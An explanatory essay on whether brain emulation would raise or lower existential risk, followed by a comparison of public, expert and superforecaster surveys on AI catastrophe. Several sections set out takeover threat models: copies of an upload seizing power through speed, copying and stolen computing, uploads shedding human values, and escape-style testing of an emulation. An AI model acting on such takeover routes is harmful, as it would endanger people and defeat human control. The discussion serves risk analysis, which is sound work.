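Specialists disagree about whether brain emulation would raise or lower the risk to humanity. Some fear that it would give sudden power to whoever controls the first uploads, while others see it as a safer route to superhuman intelligence than designed AI. The typical neuroscientist doubts that anyone will emulate a human this century, so neither side can test its view soon. Several of the arguments depend on how uploading would affect the development of AI.

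### Whether anyone could emulate a human brain

Scanning destroys a brain and captures it at a single moment. An upload could therefore remember its life only if memories survive in the brain's physical structure. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists on this question. Some had published research on how brains store memories, and the rest had appeared in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference.

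Most of the specialists surveyed (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. But only 45.6% thought that scientists could in principle read a specific memory, such as a password, from a molecule-level snapshot of a whole brain, while 32.1% thought they could not.

Respondents then considered a laboratory animal's brain, perfectly preserved with chemical fixatives and cold storage. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median. The median chance that such a brain could in theory yield an emulation with the animal's memories was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded the same animal's brain cells.

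Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* presented the survey's 40% figure as the probability of one day emulating a human brain. But the question was about an animal, assumed perfect preservation, and did not cover whether anyone would ever build the necessary technology. On a separate question about dates, which is more useful for judging that, the median respondent saw a 50% chance of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075.

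Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so probably few people replied because of an interest in uploading. The researchers who ran the survey do have that interest. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that we should abolish death, and Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation.

*Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 22% of about 2,600 neuroscientists agreed that their field will achieve "mental uploading", the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. The paper contrasts this with the 62% from the earlier survey, but that figure is a probability that emulation is possible in theory with excellent data, not a share of people who expect uploading to happen. If every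 neuroscientist put the chance of uploading at 40%, hardly any would agree that it will happen. The larger survey's response rate was also only 1.4%.

Some of the doubt is philosophical, since a neuroscientist can believe that the brain produces the mind but not that a computer could. In the same survey, 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run on different physical materials.

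Zanichelli and colleagues consider a shortage of data the main practical obstacle. Mapping is getting cheaper. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their report, projects that this will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion. Much of the saving comes from AI that traces neurons automatically. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that manually correcting the tracing of one mouse brain would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

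Recording living neurons is harder. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and most are too slow to capture individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose to study small animals exhaustively, learn to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, and apply those rules to maps of larger brains. Nobody knows whether this will work. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer an eventual $100,000 for a related feat, the first true decoding of a non-trivial memory from static brain data.

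Specialists also disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or an emulation may also need to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, individual molecules or the rest of the body. Each addition increases the amount of scanning and computation required.

Max Schons, who led the report project, gives earlier dates for brain emulation than the neuroscientists in the survey. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, quotes his estimate of about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. His estimate depends on success with a smaller brain first, and he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He may also be predicting something easier than the neuroscientists were, since they were asked to date an emulation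 that behaves indistinguishably from the original. The memo's author takes him to mean an emulation of a generic human brain with fixed connections, which could not learn or form lasting memories.

### Copying and speed

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Carl Shulman on the strategic effects of emulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is designed AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Salamon points out that anyone with enough computers can copy a digital mind as easily as other software, and can speed it up by moving it to faster hardware. Copies of one individual may also cooperate better than strangers. She warns that a "clan" of copies of a single upload could take over through economic competition or hacking.

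An example with invented numbers shows how abrupt the change could be. Suppose a company has one upload of an excellent engineer and 1,000 computers, each able to run an upload at ten times human speed. Within a day, it copies her onto every computer and can do the work of 10,000 engineers. A rival with 2,000 human engineers may have been ahead the day before, but a project that would take the rival ten years would now take the company two.

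Copying emulated engineers and running them faster help in different ways. If a problem takes one engineer ten years because each step depends on the last, 999 more copies won't solve it any sooner, but a tenfold speed-up cuts the time to a year. Neither helps much when the engineers have to wait for a physical experiment or a factory.

The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that the first emulations would be far less powerful than this. It estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, and cost around $40,000 an hour. An emulation could run at about five times human speed at most, because the chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Doing the work of 10,000 engineers would then take 2,000 emulations and 40 million chips, the memo's figure for the world's stock at the end of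 2026. With 1% of that stock, a company could run 20 emulations and do the work of 100 people.

These figures are rough and describe early emulations. An AI model helped write the memo and drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations. The memo cites a separate estimate that the brain's useful work might take only about a thousandth as much computation as a detailed biological simulation. If engineers could simplify an emulation that far without ruining it, or if chips became a thousand times cheaper, the invented example would no longer look extreme. How suddenly power shifts therefore depends heavily on how cheap computing is when emulation first works.

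### Sooner, and in the open

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because on slower computers its effects would be more gradual and societies would have longer to respond. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so by this reasoning emulation would be riskier now than it would have been then.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready once that understanding was complete, so the initial population of emulations would be larger. Presumably this would make it harder for one upload and its copies to dominate the rest. They are less sure of this prediction and say it depends more on the scenario.

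Research does seem to be moving in that order, since mapping brains is becoming feasible faster than recording their activity. But developing scanning first could work against the benefit of developing emulation early. If understanding neurons is the last step, cheap computers could accumulate for decades before researchers complete it, and the first emulations would then have millions of machines to run on.

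Computer security matters just as much in Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers' processing time, because an upload that wants another copy of itself would then have to pay for the machine. They think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal, since an upload or a criminal gang could fill the world's computers with copies.

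Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, openness makes emulation safer, because no single company or government would have a monopoly and outsiders could check the software for faults. If computers can't be secured, openness may make emulation more dangerous, because anyone able to break into a data centre would also have the software to fill it with emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg find some reasons to think that good security is possible, and tentatively recommend open science and free software. Someone more pessimistic about security should draw the opposite conclusion from their argument.

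Poor security would also endanger the uploads. A thief could copy an upload and interrogate the copy, torture it or put it to work, and the original might never find out. The legitimate owner could do harm too. Salamon describes saving an upload at a moment of peak productivity and restarting it from that copy whenever its mood changes. She adds that a government could use the same method to keep people's goals as it wants them.

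### Uploads that stop being human

Much of the hope for emulation rests on uploads having human values, but uploads might lose those values. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised software that was not designed to be upgraded. Developers could still make changes by trial and error, keep the versions that perform best and copy them everywhere. If they select for productivity, the uploads could lose their kindness without the developers noticing.

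Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, raised a similar concern at a Carboncopies workshop. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Tallinn imagined highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if uploads could gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity. Those that refused might lose out to those that agreed. Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, shared the safety writers' worry about a ruthless first upload, which could be dangerous without any change in its values.

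An upload could also differ from the original person by accident. The LessWrong memo points out that drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all change how people learn and feel, through chemical processes that current brain models mostly leave out. If an emulation got these processes slightly wrong, it might seem normal for a few minutes but become a different person over several weeks. The author thinks that person could be "effectively drunk or insane".

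Competition with uploads could harm ordinary people even if no upload wished them ill. Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* is an interview with Robin Hanson about such a society. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that humans with some investments would do well in an economy of digital minds unless someone takes their property or the human population grows enormously. This argument does not apply to people who have no investments and live on their wages.

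### Uploads as protection against AI

Salamon and Shulman think that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances. They believe that most goals a very powerful designed AI might have would leave no room for humans, whereas an upload would begin with human goals. It would also be familiar enough for people to prepare laws and safeguards before the technology arrived.

Emulation could also give careful developers more time. Countries or companies racing to build AI may neglect safety to stay ahead. Salamon imagines a developer four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would experience those four years as 4,000 years to work on safety. At the LessWrong memo's maximum of five times human speed, they would have only 20 years.

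Salamon admits that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the danger from AI would still lie ahead. Bostrom has similarly objected that developing emulation first may mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one, first the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of superhuman AI.

To illustrate the objection, again with invented numbers, suppose that going straight to superhuman AI carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and that the arrival of uploads carries a 10% risk. Starting with uploads is safer only if humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving both transitions. Since it has a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of uploads, the risk from the later transition to AI must be below about 11%. Uploads would therefore have to nearly halve the risk from AI just to offset the risk they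 added.

Some specialists doubt that uploads would help much even then. Tallinn said that using emulation to keep up with AI would be like helping horses compete with cars. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the same workshop that emulation is a terrible way to develop a self-improving mind and that an engineered AI should do better. The LessWrong memo questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can already examine an AI system's internal states more easily than a brain's, and even a decent person might behave badly after waking up as software with enormous power.

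Timing is a bigger problem. Salamon's plan requires emulation to come before AGI, and the memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The author thinks a human emulation would take at least another six months, and more likely over a year, even with superhuman AI to help, because neurons must grow in the laboratory and technicians must prepare and scan real tissue. Uploads could then help with the transition to AI only if governments paused AI development long enough to produce them. The author roughly estimates a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a pause and that uploads prove useful.

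### Does the research speed up AI?

Brain research could increase the risk from AI even if it never produces an upload. Salamon notes that emulation requires fast computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three would also help engineers build AI modelled on the brain. Trying to speed up emulation could therefore speed up dangerous AI even more.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this into a full argument against the research. Its author would welcome a true human emulation and thinks one might save humanity from AI. But a project would have to emulate parts of the brain long before it could emulate a whole person, and AI companies could copy whatever makes those parts intelligent. On this view, solving all the problems of emulation would be very good, but a difficult project is far more likely to solve between 5% and 95% of them,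 which would be bad.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers who can't measure how some part of the brain works may train a network to stand in for it, and it is much easier to train a network that works than one that works the way a human brain does. The result could be a capable mind assembled from partly human components, and there would be no good reason to expect it to have human values.

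A commenter agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but defends brain mapping. He distinguishes the cortex, which he thinks learns by one fairly uniform method, from the several thousand small groups of neurons that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. Knowing how the cortex learns could help companies build more powerful AI, but small studies already investigate this, and a map of the whole brain would add little. Researchers describe only about ten of the groups that produce drives each year. A map would show them which to study first, and what they learned might help engineers build AI with a good disposition.

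The essayist doubts that anyone can tell beforehand which research will turn out to be safe, and says too many people have accepted slightly faster AI progress in exchange for a lot of safety research and mostly got the faster progress. The commenter replies that this is a reason to examine such plans closely, not to reject them all. The essayist mainly wants to delay AGI, while the commenter thinks a long delay is unlikely and wants to use the remaining time to make AGI safe.

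Koene and Sandberg reached a milder conclusion at the Carboncopies workshop, that brain emulation research might not help AI developers very much if it can succeed without a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that it can. The conclusion is strongest for pure copying. The current plan to infer how neurons behave from their structure requires more understanding, though perhaps not an understanding of intelligence.

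The LessWrong memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. This doesn't refute the case against the research, because an average can be small when most projects achieve little, and the essay is mainly about the rare project that gets close to success. A funder could reasonably support another worm connectome and still refuse to fund an attempt to discover how the human cortex learns.

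### Harm to the emulations

Emulation research could harm emulated animals well before it threatened humanity. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) says that the moral status of these animals is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. In a talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) applies this to laboratories, arguing that an experiment too painful to perform on a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one. He favors caution because nobody can know whether a virtual mouse suffers.

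Bradley and Saad illustrate the human case with an imaginary emulation called Emma. In 2080, a company builds her from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, and engineers adjust it by trial and error until she can think. They then test whether she would harm people. They trick her into believing she has escaped, give her apparent chances to kill her enemies, and erase her memory and alter her mind whenever she chooses wrongly. They cause her stress and fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts. For office work, they often reset her to a state in which she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday.

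Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company may be wronging Emma, without claiming that the list is complete. The story isn't a forecast, and its scale is far beyond present hardware. One stage of testing fits 10 million years of Emma's experience into just under two years. At five times human speed, that would require about a million copies of her and, by the LessWrong memo's figures, 20 billion chips, or 500 times the estimated world stock. But the moral problem doesn't depend on the scale, since it would be wrong to treat even one Emma this way.

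Bradley and Saad's conclusion conflicts with both main proposals for making emulation safe. They want to delay creating minds like Emma until people know how to treat them ethically, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg think it may be safer to develop emulation sooner. Salamon suggests restarting an upload many times from the same saved state to learn how it will behave. This could make uploads more predictable and protect humanity, but Bradley and Saad object to much the same procedure, and Salamon herself accepts that moral objections might rule it out.

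### How these concerns compare with the public's

Specialists and the public both worry about harm to the uploaded person. When Thornton and colleagues asked people to rank their worries, torture came first, and Emma's treatment comes close to torture. But the public mostly imagines choosing to be uploaded and regretting it, while Bradley and Saad worry about minds that somebody creates to do a job and that never had a choice.

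Specialists discuss harm done by uploads or their owners much more than the public does. They explain how copying, speed and stolen computers could turn one person into a world power, a danger the public raises only indirectly. The gap may exist partly because the stories people hear about uploading tend to follow one person, while the danger in Salamon's account comes from having thousands of copies.

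The surveys of the public had no question about whether uploading might lead to a takeover by designed AI. Specialists often connect the two, because brain research might speed up AI, and uploads might build it or help control it. Someone who responds to news about uploading with worries about AI may therefore be confused by films or may have noticed a real connection. Researchers studying such comments would need to look at people's reasons as well as the topic they raise.

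Specialists also discuss the gradual replacement of humans, in terms of property, wages and the loss of human values through competition. The closest item on Thornton and colleagues' list, the impact on humanity as a species, ranked low.

The evidence from specialists consists of arguments, so it doesn't show how common each concern is among them. A few people produced much of it. Sandberg alone helped to write the 2008 roadmap and the analysis of emulation's dangers, wrote on the ethics, and spoke at the workshop. The surveys of neuroscientists covered whether and when emulation might be possible, but not whether it would be dangerous. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who work on emulation about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

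## How public and expert views of AI risk compare

Researchers and pollsters have asked thousands of people about the danger from designed AI, but nobody seems to have surveyed emulation specialists about catastrophe. All the evidence in this section is about designed AI. The public is less hopeful about AI than AI researchers are, and probably more likely to expect it to end humanity. AI safety specialists are about as alarmed as the most worried part of the public. However, the public was less worried than the experts about one specific and much smaller disaster.

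### Asking everyone the same question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers the fairest comparison because its organisers ask different groups identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced the project, describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, the general public and experts such as computer scientists, economists and technologists.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public said 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower.

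The public may have given a lower figure because it expects AI to advance more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. People who think AI will stay weak for another decade have less reason to expect it to bring down a power grid.

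Even the experts may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. All three groups expected that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could do at this level of reliability would be between three and four hours long. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already do tasks longer than three hours.

The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI directly kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

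| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before that happened. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

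The institute's published highlights don't give the public's answer on this larger catastrophe, so the two groups can be compared only on the question about 50 deaths. Combining the expert figures into one overall probability also requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, with nothing in between, would get 6% by 2100. LEAP had asked how likely these futures were in an earlier wave. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that panellists were in effect predicting what the panel would later conclude about AI progress, and that LEAP had reported their answers as the probability of the progress itself. The LEAP team corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

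### Hope and fear are different things

The Pew Research Center has also compared the public with experts, though it asked about AI's general effects and not about catastrophe. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more personal control over it and worried that governments would regulate it too little. According to a news summary, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

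LEAP asked a similar question in spring 2026 and found that 57.5% of its experts expected a positive effect, almost the same share as among Pew's experts. But 42% of its public panel also expected a positive effect, more than twice Pew's figure. Pew's later polls suggest that Americans had hardly become fonder of AI in the meantime. LEAP's public members answer questions about AI every month, which may make them unusual. The answer options may also matter. Two-thirds of LEAP's public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, whereas Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) put the share at about half. LEAP's public was more positive than Pew's on one question and more negative on the other, as we might expect if more of Pew's respondents had chosen a middle answer or said they weren't sure.

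A person can expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer, and still expect it to crash a power grid at some point. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group in LEAP, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States, but they also gave the highest probability that AI would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The gap Pew found between experts and the public is mainly in what they hope for from AI, and it doesn't show that they disagree about how likely extinction is.

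### A quarter of Americans, or three-quarters

The share of Americans who appear to fear that AI will wipe out humanity varied widely across national polls in 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, in which 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

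The wording could account for most of this range. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity would tell the first pollster that extinction isn't likely, but she might tell the second that the risk is moderate and the third that she is somewhat concerned. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey of AI authors also gave 5%, so many AI researchers might be among Quinnipiac's 73%.

Polls also find more concern when the question uses a weaker verb. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Concern about technology of any kind should be at least as common as concern about AI. But people can more easily believe that something "could potentially threaten" humanity than that it will end it. People who had worked in the technology industry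 were at least as concerned as others, at 43%.

Recent events may also have raised the September figures. Both polls came after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development, and in the same month as the public argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. About half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned of extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

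The rise in worry since 2023 seems to have come mainly from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% more recently, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. An average for the whole public therefore hides a growing political difference. The *Politico* poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

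Public concern about AI has grown more slowly of late. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a late-June survey in which concern kept rising among young adults, along with worry about jobs. Among all adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 (Knight, 2026, *Pew survey*), but only one point above the 51% in Pew's earlier comparison with experts.

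Unease about AI is also common outside the United States. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) found that 41% of 2,000 people in the UK said they were afraid of AI, while 24% thought it was positive for humanity. In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of respondents thought AI's risks to society outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Neither question mentioned extinction, so someone worried only about losing a job could have given the negative answer to both.

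### Believing in extinction without worrying about it

Jain's poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but didn't name it. Only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Most of those who named AI didn't expect extinction, and were presumably thinking of something like jobs.

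Jain suggests that a danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some people may also have told the pollster that extinction was likely without having thought much about it. In either case, a high number in a poll is poor evidence that people often worry about AI, or that they would bring it up if nobody asked.

AI researchers show a similar pattern. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The search for participants was very wide. It collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four areas of computer science since 2020, including scientists from other fields who only applied AI and social scientists who studied it. The team emailed 99,516 of them in summer 2024. The response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire,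 and the 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of those invited.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into provisional categories. The team then revised the categories and coded the rest, assigning each answer up to three categories.

| Main worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
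| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. They put the fear of making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share human interests under alignment and control, and the fear that humans would lose their agency under disempowerment. The last five rows add up to at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers had more than one of these codes. That total is a better estimate of how many researchers put some version of dangerous advanced AI first. It is still well below the roughly 20% for misuse and malicious use combined.

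O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about what people do with it. One respondent stressed that the danger was people using AI far more "stupid" than Skynet for their own benefit, not a rogue machine. Half of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5% of these worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable. Sceptics were much more likely to worry about hype.

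The question asked for one worry, and people don't choose their top worry by probability alone. They may name a harm that is already happening, or one they could do something about, over one that seems worse but more remote. The voters who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher show that people can think a harm is likely without making it their top concern. A researcher who thinks extinction has only a 1% chance may still name it first because so much is at stake. We can therefore infer little from the 3% about how probable researchers think extinction is, or from the 5% median from 2023 about how often they think about it.

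### Shared worries and unshared hopes

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the UK public by reusing questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had asked in 2023. Both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

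Researchers and the UK public disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The Lowy Institute's figure is much higher, at 64%, but people in the British survey could answer that risks and benefits were balanced, while the institute reports only two answers. Its poll is also three years newer.

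The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they looked at UK researchers separately. Researchers who worried about the social effects of AI may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make researchers look more like the public than they are.

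O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Members of the public were more often unsure or sceptical.

Many specialists share the public's worry about people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents. Researchers most often named malicious use as their main worry, and the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. Many Americans fear both misuse and autonomous AI, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

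### What a median of 5% leaves out

In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, but the mean for the same wording was 16.2%. A few high estimates can produce a gap like this. Suppose that three of ten researchers say 1%, three say 5%, and the others say 10%, 20%, 50% and 64%. The median is 5%, but the last two estimates pull the mean up to 16.2%. A reader given only the median wouldn't learn about those two estimates. If given only the mean, they might take 16.2% as a typical answer, though six of the ten said 5% or less.

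*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, reports that 38% of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. It cites this as support for a "broad consensus" that the threat is serious, but the same result could equally be described as 62% putting the chance below 10%. Whether 10% is a high risk depends on the decision being made. It would be tolerable in a business investment but not in air travel.

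The figures the public hears most often come from the upper part of this range. The treaty proposal quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei, who has given 10% to 25%. People who judge expert opinion by famous scientists and company leaders will therefore think the typical AI researcher is more alarmed than the survey suggests.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to using researchers as forecasters. They also point out that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk, and they argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. The survey team concedes the point about forecasting skill. It tried to avoid attracting mainly people worried about extinction by limiting what the invitation revealed about the survey's content.

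The objection about forecasting is strong if someone uses the 5% to estimate the actual risk, but weaker if they use the survey to learn what AI researchers believe. The spread of answers shows much of the researchers' disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection and anchoring (the pull of a number people have recently seen) as weaknesses of expert surveys in general.

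The choice of experts affects the results more than most of these details do. The 59 safety leaders who answered in February 2026 were attending a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest was no lower than the median among AI researchers in 2023.

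These leaders also expected very capable AI sooner. Half of them gave at least an even chance that AI could automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, by 2033. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, their median date was 2050. LEAP's definition covered only non-physical work, so the leaders expected a harder milestone 17 years earlier. Their earlier dates might explain some of their greater alarm, but among the leaders, the link between expecting AI sooner and estimating a higher risk was weak.

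### Superforecasters and the experts they didn't believe

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

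Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Some of the agreement within groups may be artificial, because the organisers' background material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

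Experts and superforecasters agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked them to divide money and researchers' time among several catastrophic risks, both groups gave AI the largest share on nearly every question. A 0.38% risk is still large compared with most other threats to humanity's survival, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight can have the same priorities.

The organisers later scored the forecasts that had come due by 2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that score in summer 2025. People with more accurate short-term forecasts did not consistently give higher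 or lower estimates of existential risk.

This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' low figure because of their track record, but it doesn't show that the experts are right. A forecaster could badly underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that humanity will survive AI. Superforecasters do seem to have learned from underestimating AI's capabilities. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did, and by June they thought a deadly or very costly AI event more likely than the experts did.

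### Catastrophes by 2030

Another group of experts is much more worried about the next few years. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, summarised in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% on average. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers and answer again. The experts judged that if companies and governments add no new safeguards, 18 of 24 types of risk have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The types they expected to do the most harm included dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power.

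Their definition of catastrophe makes some of this less surprising. Besides deaths and financial losses, it includes civilisation-scale harms that can't be measured in lives or money, such as the collapse of privacy or of democratic norms. Someone who thinks AI is already destroying privacy could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

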